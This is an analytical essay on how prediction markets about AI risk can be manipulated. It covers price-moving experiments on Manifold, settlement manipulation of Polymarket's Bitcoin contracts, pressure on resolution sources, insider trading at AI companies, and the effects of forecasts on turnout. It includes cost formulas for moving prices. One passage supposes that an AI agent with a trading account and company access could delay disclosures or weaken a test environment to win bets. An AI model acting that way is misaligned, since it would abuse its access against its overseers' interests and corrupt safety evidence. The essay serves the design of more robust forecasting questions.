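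Some of the precautions take so little effort that an author can adopt them even if the evidence for them is weak. She can name a source that already publishes the figure, write the rules in plain sentences and, if she includes edge cases, cover them fully. But choosing subjects for their low dispute rates would be a mistake, because a market on NVIDIA's share price, for example, would settle cleanly but provide almost no evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

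Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest field experiments that vary contract features. A platform could test questions about AI risk this way without waiting years for the outcomes. It could write two versions of a question, show each to 50 randomly chosen forecasters, and ask them how they would resolve the same ten invented incidents. If 48 of the 50 agree on nearly every incident under one version, but the forecasters given the other version split 30 to 20 on several, the platform would know within a week which version to publish.

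## Moving the price: the experiment on 817 Manifold markets

People can move a market's price by betting, even when the question is clearly worded. A campaigner for regulation might buy "yes" in a market on an AI disaster so that journalists report an alarming probability, and an AI company facing a parliamentary hearing might buy "no". In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets on 817 Manifold markets to test whether they could manipulate prices, and could still detect the effects two months later. Many economists have thought that such attempts would fail, because other traders can make money by correcting a distorted price.

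### Random bets on Manifold

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. In one group they bought enough "yes" shares to raise each price by 5 percentage points. In another they bought enough "no" shares to lower each price by 5 points, and they left the third group alone. They then recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

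The bets put the first two groups 10 points apart. In their preregistered plan, Rasooly and Rozzi guessed that the gap would shrink to about 3 points within a week, but it shrank much less.

| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | 100% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

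The last figure is the least precise, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 8 points. It includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where the price had gone to roughly 0% or 100% whatever the researchers did. In the 771 markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

Rasooly and Rozzi spent at most $2 on each bet. Traders used a currency called mana, which they could convert into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar, and Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost them more than 200 mana. Other traders stood to gain even less by correcting a bet. If a market stood at 50% and cost the full $2 to move, a trader who knew that 50% was right could expect to earn less than ten cents by undoing the bet.

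Most of the markets also drew little attention. Rasooly and Rozzi report that only 104 of the roughly 550 markets where they placed bets had any trades in the previous 24 hours. The distortion faded faster in those markets and in others that attracted more attention.

| Feature of the market | Gap after a week, with the feature | Gap after a week, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
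| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Many traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Many comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |
| High total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers couldn't assign these features at random, so the markets may also have differed in other ways. But all five differences are in the direction the researchers had predicted. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, about 63% of the effect remained after a week.

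AI was the most common subject, with 103 markets. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets due to resolve after 2025 because other platforms host few of them, and noted that such markets might be easier to manipulate. Many questions about AI risk resolve much later than 2025.

### Why traders only partly undo a bet

Manifold uses an *automated market maker*, a program that holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and will always trade at a price set by a formula. Rasooly and Rozzi modelled what happens when an outsider buys enough "yes" shares from such a program to raise the price from 50% to 55%.

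1. Before the purchase, each trader holds the bet that suits her at a price of 50%, given her own belief and her dislike of risk.
2. At 55%, "yes" is dearer and "no" is cheaper. Every trader now wants fewer "yes" shares or more "no" shares, so the price starts to fall.
3. As it falls, betting against the event becomes less profitable but stays risky. In a standard version of the model, a trader who believes in 50% would stake about 9% of her money against a price of 55%, but only 2% against a price of 51%, ignoring the effect of her own trade.
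4. The outsider keeps his shares. To bring the price all the way back to 50%, the other traders would together have to hold a larger bet against the event than they did at the start. At 50% they have no reason to, so the price settles somewhere above it.

In the researchers' simulation with 11 traders, whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the price went only about 40% of the way back. With 61 traders it went 82% of the way back, because the larger group had more money in total and each trader needed to take only a small extra risk.

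Traders who learn from the price undo even less of the bet. In the model, each trader's new belief is λ*p* + (1 − λ)π, where π is her original belief, *p* is the price and λ is the weight she gives the price. With λ = 0.4, a trader who starts at 50% and sees a price of 55% updates to 52%, so she thinks the price is only 3 points too high. At that value of λ, the price recovered by 33%. When traders trusted the price completely, it did not recover at all.

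This would explain why markets with a Metaculus forecast resisted better, since their traders had another number to consult. But many prices may have stayed where they were because nobody looked. The experiment cannot easily separate the two explanations, and the difference doesn't matter to someone reading the price.

### The same experiment with real money

Mana could not be exchanged for cash, so traders might have been more alert with real money at stake. From December 2024 to February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi bet on 110 Manifold markets that used Sweepcash, a currency each unit of which was worth roughly a dollar. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5, because their first results were already circulating and a series of identical moves might have made traders suspicious. They spent an average of $15.72 per market.

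The gap fell from 8 points to 4.6 in six days, so 58% of the effect remained. Prices recovered faster than in the first experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with a trade in the previous day, 57% of the effect remained in Sweepcash markets and 49% in mana markets. With so few Sweepcash markets, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that real money protected the price. Manifold announced the end of Sweepcash markets on 13 February 2025, so the experiment could not run longer.

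### The evidence that manipulation fails

Earlier experiments had mostly found that manipulation didn't work. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reviews several, including a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. Some participants also earned a bonus for a high market price. The rest knew that someone might be pushing prices up, allowed for it, and kept the price about as accurate as before.

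*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea and Porter, 2008) describes a related experiment in which some traders were paid to mislead outsiders who were forecasting an asset's value from its market price. The traders tried, but the outsiders' forecasts got no worse.

In the model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009), a manipulator who trades without regard to the facts loses money on average to better-informed traders. If nobody knows which way the manipulator wants to push the price, the hope of that profit gives people a reason to do research, which can make the average price more accurate. The profit has to be large enough to be worth their time, however, and ten cents would not pay for much research on AI safety.

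Field evidence seemed consistent with this. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their final effect was close to zero when compared with similar horses he had not bet on.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) covers three election markets. In October 2004 a single trader on the site TradeSports drove the market's odds of George W. Bush's re-election from 54% to 10% in three minutes, and the price recovered within an hour. In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, newspapers reported 19 accusations of outright manipulation, and the odds usually returned to about their earlier level within days. The New York cases are weak evidence, since an accusation doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the odds.

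The third case was an experiment in 2000, in which one of the two researchers made 11 rounds of random trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, worth $3,116 in total, or about 2% of all trading. The average effect on prices fell by half within two hours and disappeared within twelve. When he traded in both of the site's linked markets, one on the winner and one on the vote share, as someone with inside information might have done, the effect lasted about a day.

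### Why the results differ

Rhode and Strumpf point out that all their markets were large and busy, with a wide range of opinions. Bettors on a presidential election can also check polls and news every day. In 2000 the Iowa site had a second market on the same vote, and its prices hardly moved when the researcher traded only in the first. A typical Manifold market in the 2023–24 experiment had nothing comparable.

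Camerer's design also made a lasting effect less likely. He withdrew his money, so the other bettors could restore the odds without taking on extra risk, and his bets could have a lasting effect only if people learned something from them. The size of the move may matter as well. A 44-point drop in three minutes without any news looks more suspicious than a 5-point change, which looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Eleven rounds of trades in two linked markets can show that most of an effect disappears, but reliably detecting a distortion of two or three points several weeks later took hundreds of markets.

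Manipulators in the earlier laboratory experiments also had modest incentives, because they bore their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed this restraint by paying their manipulator more when outside forecasters made bigger mistakes, regardless of any trading losses. The manipulator also knew the true answer and had a third of all the money in the market. The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the traders' information was 0.69 in an ordinary market and 0.59 in one with extra money but no manipulator. With the manipulator it was 0.02, so the price was useless as a forecast.

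They ran only one session of each kind, with eight ordinary traders, and deliberately favoured the manipulator. But an AI company could easily supply far more than a third of the money in a market where a few dozen people have staked $20 each, and might accept the losses as an advertising expense.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about large traders by simulating an election market with one rich, biased trader. She moved the price in proportion to her share of the market's money and the size of her error. Other traders corrected the price, but more slowly if they copied it or were reluctant to change their minds. The other traders received a new, imperfect signal about the true state of the race in every period. Traders in a market on whether AI will cause a catastrophe before 2040 may go months without such a signal, so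 the price could stay distorted for much longer.

### What it costs to double a probability

The simplest version of Manifold's formula gives the cost of moving a price. Suppose that the program holds *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares. The price is *n*/(*n* + *y*), and each trade has to leave the product *yn* unchanged. Raising the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ then costs

√(*yn*) × [√(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − √(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀))].

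For a move from 10% to 20%, the square roots in the brackets are 1/2 and 1/3, so the cost is √(*yn*)/6. A market with 900 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares has a price of 100/1,000 = 10%. Since √(900 × 100) = 300, raising its price to 20% costs $300/6 = $50. Someone could have set up this market by putting in $300 when the price was 50%.

A campaigner should expect to lose less than the $50 she spends, because it buys her 350 "yes" shares, each worth $1 if the disaster happens. If the true chance is 10%, the shares are worth $35 on average, so her expected loss is $15. If other traders restored the price ten times and she pushed it back up each time, she would spend another $500 and expect to lose another $150.

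A company that wants to lower the market's probability from 20% to 10% has to spend more up front, because "no" shares are expensive when an event is unlikely. In the same market, it would pay $300 for 350 "no" shares. But if the true chance of disaster is 20%, those shares are worth $280 on average, so its expected loss is only $20. If nothing goes wrong, the company makes a $50 profit.

Very small probabilities are the easiest to inflate. Doubling the price from 1% to 2% costs about $13 in this market, and a newspaper could then report that the chance of an AI catastrophe had doubled. The 2004 attack on Bush's price arguably achieved publicity. Rhode and Strumpf note that it cost about $20,000 and attracted wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

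Long deadlines discourage people from correcting the price. Suppose a trader is sure that the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 10%, and the market says 20%. She can buy "no" at 80 cents and expect to receive 90 cents on average when the market resolves. That is a return of 12.5% over ten years, or about 1.2% a year, which is less than many savings accounts pay. Unless the platform pays interest on her stake, she has little reason to make the trade.

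On Polymarket, a manipulator may be able to move the displayed probability without buying anything, because it is usually the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If those offers are 10 and 18 cents, a new offer to buy at 16 cents raises the displayed probability from 14% to 17% before anyone trades, though someone may accept the offer and sell to the manipulator.

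### Making a price harder to move

A sponsor can make the price harder to move by putting more money into the automated market maker. The cost of moving the price rises in proportion, so if the sponsor had put in $30,000 instead of $300, the campaigner would need $5,000 to move it from 10% to 20%. The extra money might also attract more well-informed traders, who could win some of it. However, Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a distortion of a given size would probably last longer in such a market, because cautious traders would have to risk more to undo it. A subsidy deters manipulators with only $50 to spend, but it may not deter a large company unless it also attracts traders with substantial funds.

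Limiting how much each person can bet addresses the problem of wealth more directly, and Smart and colleagues recommend considering limits where a platform can enforce them. PredictIt, an American site, had a limit of $3,500 per market in 2025, while Kalshi has said it can handle individual trades of up to $100 million. But a limit also restricts traders who want to correct the price, and a determined manipulator can get around it by recruiting friends.

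Readers can protect themselves from brief attacks by using an average price. The 2004 attack moved Bush's price by 44 points for less than an hour, which would change a 30-day average by at most 44/720 = 0.06 points. But averaging would have done little against Rasooly and Rozzi's bets, whose effect on the price was probably still more than 3 points after a month. An average also responds slowly to real news. If an accident raises the true chance from 10% to 40%, the 30-day average will be only 20% ten days later.

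An independent forecast of the same question seems more promising, since the Manifold markets with a counterpart on Metaculus recovered 47% in the first week, compared with 23% for those without one. Only 9% of the markets had a counterpart, so the evidence is thin. The forecast won't be independent if the people making it look up the market price first. Publishing both numbers would at least give readers a reason to ask why they differed. Distrust can make even an unmanipulated price less useful, since Choo, Kaplan and Zultan found that decision-makers made too little use of market prices when they merely suspected manipulation.

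For questions about AI risk that run for decades, a panel of scored forecasters is probably safer than a small market. Nobody can gain influence over a panel's median by spending more, and its members don't have to tie up their own money for years. But the organiser has to control who joins. When 37 people had forecast the Metaculus question about alignment experts in 2029, ten new accounts all giving very high answers would have moved a simple median from the 19th lowest of the original forecasts to the 24th lowest. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the effect could have been larger.

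Question writers should also avoid using a market price as a resolution source. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets about their own price from the experiment because they might be trivial to manipulate, and a question about another market's price can be almost as easy to manipulate. If a question asks whether the $300 market above will show more than 15% at noon on 1 December, anyone can make it resolve "yes" by spending about $26 in that market. A question writer who wants to know whether concern about AI is rising could ask about the median of a named panel instead.

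## Changing the outcome to win the bet

Someone who buys shares only to move a market's price usually expects to lose money when the question resolves, but someone who can change the event itself may be able to win the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports strong evidence that traders changed the outcomes of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts by trading Bitcoin itself in the last seconds before settlement.

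### Ten seconds before the close

Each "up" contract paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. An automated service called Chainlink supplied both prices by combining data from many exchanges. If Bitcoin was slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, a trader holding "up" contracts could buy enough Bitcoin to push the price back up to its starting level, collect on the contracts and then sell the Bitcoin.

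Polymarket launched the contracts on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared the next eight weeks of trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, with a period in 2025 before any such contracts existed. After the launch, the gap between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of a window, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% larger. In roughly 6% of windows, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents near the end, so pushing the price could easily decide the outcome. The increase in those windows was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the last price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by traders reacting to news should have lasted.

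To test whether the pushes worked, the researchers flagged the 10% of windows with the most lopsided trading at the end (1,613 of 16,073). A side that cost at least 90 cents with ten seconds left normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a push went against it.

The Bitcoin market is much larger than the market in these contracts. In a typical window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. But a manipulator has to outweigh other traders for only a few seconds, and Bitcoin's price typically moved by less than 0.07% over a whole window. The flagged windows also fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when it takes less money to move the price.

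Hedging probably does not explain the late Bitcoin purchases. A trader who has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying some. But the pushes often overturned contracts that were nearly decided. The value of such a contract hardly depends on small movements in Bitcoin, so there was almost nothing to offset. A hedger would also have bought gradually as the risk built up.

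Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 accounts. Together, the 821 accounts gained $8.2 million in the flagged windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged windows, and market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. These sums are less certain than the evidence that late trades changed outcomes. The study counted an account as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Lucky traders selected this way would also have large profits in those windows and none elsewhere.

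Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts used the same price source, but the gap between buying and selling rose by only about 7% at the end, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Over a longer window, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting point for one push to bring it back. If the price moves at random, the chance that it ends within reach of a given push is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length, so tripling the window cuts that chance by 42%. The measured difference was larger, perhaps because fewer traders knew the trick. The fifteen-minute figures come from the months before the five-minute contracts launched.

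On 14 August 2026, weeks after the press reported the study's first version, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contracts on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the result by only a sixth as much. The new rule worked without Polymarket having to identify any manipulators. From then until the end of October, when one side cost at least 90 cents, the other side won 2.5% of the time with a push in its favour and 2.0% of the time without one.

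### When forcing an outcome pays

Suppose a trader buys *N* contracts at an average price of *p* dollars, and forcing the outcome costs her *C*. Each contract then pays $1, so she makes a profit if

*N* × (1 − *p*) > *C*.

If her attempt succeeds only with probability *r*, she expects a profit if *N* × (*r* − *p*) is greater than *C*.

In the Bitcoin case, the cost of changing the outcome comes from a trade in another market. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 "up" contracts that cost 5 cents each, and tries to push the price up by buying $1 million of Bitcoin and selling it again. The push might cost her $1,000 in fees and unfavourable prices. If it were certain to work, she would gain 20,000 × 0.95 = $19,000 on the contracts. If it works 34% of the time, she gains 20,000 × (0.34 − 0.05) = $5,800 on average, or $4,800 after the cost of the push. With a 2.5% chance of success, as under the averaging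 rule, she would lose $500 on the contracts on average, plus the cost of the push.

Now suppose the market is about whether a chief executive will use a certain word in a speech, and she buys 50,000 "yes" contracts at 20 cents each. They cost $10,000 and pay $50,000 if she says the word, for a profit of $40,000. Her only deterrent is some risk of embarrassment or prosecution. An executive who would never bet might still say the word to help a friend who had.

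A small market limits the profit, because the price would rise long before she had bought 50,000 contracts. But saying a word takes no more effort in a large market than in a small one. A sponsor can defend against price manipulation by adding money to a market, which makes its price harder to push, but this also lets someone who controls the outcome place a larger bet on it.

### Words spoken for a market

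On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that people on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words speakers would use during the call. According to DL News, Armstrong told listeners he had been a little distracted because he was tracking the market.

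There is no sign that Armstrong had placed a bet himself. He seems to have changed the outcome as a joke, so people who control an outcome can be tempted to change it even if they don't stand to profit. A market on whether the head of an AI company will say "existential risk" at a parliamentary hearing would have the same weakness, because the speaker might say it only after hearing about the market.

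### Pressure on the people who report the answer

Changing a report can be easier than changing the event it describes. In November 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, and used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, to resolve it. 404 Media reports that the map briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared from the map after the market resolved. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, some traders stood to make a profit of as much as 33,000%.

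The Institute for the Study of War confirms in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that someone made an unauthorised edit, and apologises for it. Responsible Statecraft adds that the institute removed the employee. The statement doesn't mention betting, and it dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, while 404 Media puts the false advance on the morning of the 15th. The motive therefore remains unproven. The institute now marks the map as provisional while staff are editing it and as final once they finish, so question writers can specify which version counts.

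In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit central Israel on 10 March. Polymarket had a market on the date of such a strike. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people who had bet against a strike that day vowed to kill him if he didn't rewrite the story. At least one also offered him a share of the profits, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian considered revising the report but stood by it and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved, according to NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike*.

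The two cases call for opposite rules about timing. If a report had to stand for a week before it counted, the false advance on the map would not have counted, but gamblers would have had a week to threaten Fabian. If the first published version were final, threatening him would have been pointless, but the false map would have counted. Requiring two of three independent sources to agree would help in both cases.

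Question writers should consider this risk before naming a single safety researcher or a small evaluation organisation as the source for an AI incident. The person who checks whether a model copied itself to an outside computer may have no security staff and may not know the market exists. Writers can at least ask the source's permission first and keep large sums from depending on one person's report.

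### AI company staff who know the date

Markets on AI releases have a few thousand potential insiders, because staff know about launches before the public does. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious, but people who follow AI closely might have guessed that a release was near.

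OpenAI has dismissed one employee over prediction market trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting *Wired*, says that an executive told staff the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced insider trading charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he used confidential Google data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were about search trends, not AI. According to Fortune (2026), Google told the Associated Press that he had found the material with a tool available to all employees.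 If that is right, nearly everyone who works at a company can be a potential insider.

Insiders can bet on what they know, or they can change the outcome to win the bet. An engineer who knows that a model will be released on Thursday and buys "yes" makes the market's forecast more accurate, at the expense of whoever sold to her. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets add information. But some of the people who know the release date can also change it. If a model is due two days before a market's deadline, an engineer who holds "no" could report a doubtful fault and ask for three more days of testing. Her colleagues would probably struggle to tell this from ordinary caution.

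The bets that matter most for AI risk involve safety decisions. An employee who has bet "no" on whether the company will disclose a serious incident this year has a reason to argue for delaying publication until January. One who has bet "yes" on whether a model will escape its test environment could weaken the environment. An AI agent with a trading account and access to the company's computers would have the same opportunities, and researchers have already let an AI model trade real money on Kalshi.

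### What the rules forbid

American law allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the exchanges, has told them that they have their own duty to monitor trading and enforce their rules, as the law firm King & Spalding explains.

On 23 March 2026 Polymarket published rules that prohibit trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bar anyone with "authority or influence sufficient to affect the outcome" from trading on it (Polymarket, 2026). The rules cover both its American exchange and the offshore site where most of its trading takes place, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). The same day, Kalshi announced technical measures to stop politicians from trading on their own campaigns (Venable, *Kalshi and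 Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny*, 2026).

Employers have rules too. OpenAI prohibits staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Apple restricted its employees' use of these markets in a filing that AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) covered in November. At least half of the systemically important American banks limit their staff's personal trades, but markets on what someone will say remain a concern, according to Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

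Such rules raise *C* by adding the risk of dismissal or prison, which probably deters many people who would have to trade under their own names. They are less useful when a friend places the bet. Kalshi can obtain a list of election candidates, but nobody publishes a list of the engineers who could delay a model. A ban on trading also does not cover Armstrong's joke, because he could change the outcome without trading.

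### Rewards that do not pay for harm

Economists studied this problem before prediction markets became popular. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse markets inside companies, where the traders are often the employees whose work determines the outcome. They study how much manipulation to expect and how it affects prices.

Suppose a trader holds *x* contracts that each pay $1, and can move the probability in her favour by *e* at a cost of *ke*²/2. Her expected gain before that cost is *xe*, so she does best by choosing *e* = *x*/*k*, and people with larger positions make more effort. Every "yes" contract has a matching "no", so the two sides' efforts cancel out if *k* is the same for everyone. They don't cancel if one side's task is easier. In a company's market on whether a safety tool will be ready by June, delaying the tool is much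 easier than finishing it early, so the market itself makes "no" more likely.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo, in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009), look for scoring rules under which no forecaster gains by causing harm. Take a forecaster who reports a probability *q* that a year will pass without an accident. A reward based on the Brier score might pay her

- $100 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²) if there is no accident, and
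- $100 × (1 − *q*²) if there is one.

If she reports 20%, she receives $36 in a safe year and $96 after an accident, so she gains $60 if an accident happens. The organiser can remove this incentive by adding $100 to everyone's reward in a safe year. She then receives $136 in a safe year and $96 after an accident. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so she still does best by reporting her true probability.

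The bonus is expensive because the organiser has to pay it to everyone who might cause an accident. With 1,000 forecasters, a safe year costs an extra $100,000. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any mechanism that never rewards harm costs more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of participants.

The organiser must also know which answer is harmful, which can be difficult with AI incidents. If the question resolves on whether a company *reports* an accident, a bonus for a year without reports would reward insiders for keeping accidents secret. A $100 bonus also would not deter someone with a $40,000 bet on another site.

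### Which AI questions one person could force

Often one answer is much easier to force than the other.

| Question | Who could force "yes" | Who could force "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Will a named chief executive say "superintelligence" at a hearing? | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| Will a company release a nearly finished model by 1 June? | The head of the company | Anyone able to delay it |
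| Will any developer report that a model copied itself without permission? | An employee who stages a copy, or a developer that makes a false report | Nobody |
| Will the median of 2,000 researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Will an AI system prove a named mathematical conjecture by 2030? | Nobody | Nobody, if several companies have capable models |

The last two still depend on honest reporting, because a survey organiser could falsify the results. But no participant could force the answer, since one researcher's reply hardly changes the median of 2,000 replies, and betting on a conjecture doesn't affect whether it is true.

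Questions about whether *any* incident will happen are especially vulnerable to manipulation, because a single staged incident is enough. If such incidents occur at random at an average of 0.2 a year, there is an 82% chance that a year has none, and therefore an 82% chance that one staged incident would change the answer. If a question instead asks whether there will be at least 20 incidents of a kind that averages 20 a year, one extra incident changes the answer only if there would otherwise have been exactly 19. The chance of that is about 9%. A manipulator could still wait until late December to see whether the count was at 19, much as the Bitcoin traders waited for the last ten seconds.

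A contract that pays in proportion to the number of incidents removes the large reward for staging the one that crosses a threshold. If each contract pays one cent per incident, up to 100 incidents, someone with 50,000 contracts gains $500 by staging one more, whether the count is 3 or 19. If the same person instead held 50,000 yes-or-no contracts, bought at 20 cents each and paying $1, they could make a $40,000 profit by staging the incident that crossed the threshold.

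Counting events doesn't help when the event may happen only once, such as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Nobody could guarantee a "no", and winning the bet would be of little use to anyone able to cause a "yes". The smaller events that forecasters watch as warnings are easier to stage, so a question about them should exclude incidents caused deliberately and name an independent investigator to decide which incidents were deliberate.

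## When publishing a forecast changes what happens

A published forecast can change an event even when nobody has bet on it, because people read the probability and act on it. A voter who sees that her candidate has an 88% chance of winning may decide to stay at home. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested this in *Projecting Confidence* with two experiments, one on how people understand election forecasts and one on whether the forecasts make them vote less.

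### An election with a $1 vote

In the first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race that included a candidate who shared their views. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the probability of winning, and some saw both. An expected share of 55% corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. On average, people who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About 9% of those who saw only the probability gave roughly the same number as their estimate of the vote share, a mix-up similar to the one in LEAP's scenario question.

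The second experiment was a game with real costs, which 1,171 people played for five rounds.

1. Each player started with $15. Before every round, the researchers put her on one of two teams at random.
2. She saw each team's projected vote share and its probability of winning. These supposedly came from a poll of the players, but the researchers had drawn them at random.
3. She could pay $1 to vote, which the instructions said would raise her team's chance.
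4. She gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it lost.

Players voted less as the forecast probability moved away from 50%. A forecast 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

Casting the deciding vote in a round was worth $4 to a player, the difference between winning $2 and losing $2, so a purely selfish player should have voted only if her vote had more than a 25% chance of being decisive. The players didn't reason this way. In a follow-up experiment, telling players that their group had about 500 members rather than about 30 made no difference. They seem to have considered only whether their vote could plausibly matter, and a very high or very low forecast probability suggested that it wouldn't.

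### The dispute about real elections

Before the 2016 presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Westwood and colleagues argue that effects as large as those in their game could matter in states this close.

However, lower turnout changes the winner only if it hurts one side more. Suppose two candidates would each get 500,000 votes. If a forecast keeps 1% of each candidate's supporters at home, the race is still tied. If it keeps home 1% of the supporters of the candidate it shows ahead, and none of her opponent's, she loses by 5,000 votes, or about half a percentage point. In the game, the researchers found no evidence that high and low probabilities had different effects. Their argument that forecasts hurt Clinton relies more on who saw the forecasts, since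 the sites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences. In the first experiment, seeing a probability also made people more certain mainly when their own candidate was ahead.

Andrew Gelman (2020) reviews the objections in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said the first experiment showed that people were underconfident. This is partly right, because people who saw an 87% chance of winning put the candidate's chance at only about 70%. But they also greatly overestimated the margin, and voters may well pay more attention to the margin when deciding whether their vote is needed.

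Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that people misread these forecasts. He doubted that this affected turnout, because four of their studies, with 854 people in total, found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues' first experiment didn't find a clear effect on intentions either, with about 93% saying they would vote whichever forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues replied that people can say they will vote without giving anything up, and that voting fell once it cost something. Urminsky also pointed out that the effect may be self-limiting. In a close race, the probability is near 50% and misleads people only slightly, while in a lopsided race, a few missing votes don't change the result.

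Gelman was undecided. He generally distrusts claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, but a small effect could change the result of a close election. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes accept in their *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* that they can't say whether forecasts decided the 2016 election. The French overseas territories provide stronger evidence that news of the likely winner can reduce turnout. Turnout there was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But an exit poll comes close to announcing the result, so a forecast published weeks earlier should have a much smaller effect.

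Forecasts may have more influence on a few powerful people than on millions of voters. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference in 2016 partly because it was confident that Clinton would win. James Comey, then head of the FBI, said he had been certain she would win when he told Congress he was reopening an investigation into her emails. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's model mishandled partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Their price on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. A small number of executives and officials also make the decisions about releasing or regulating an AI model, and they may read the forecasts.

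### Whether a public forecast can be correct

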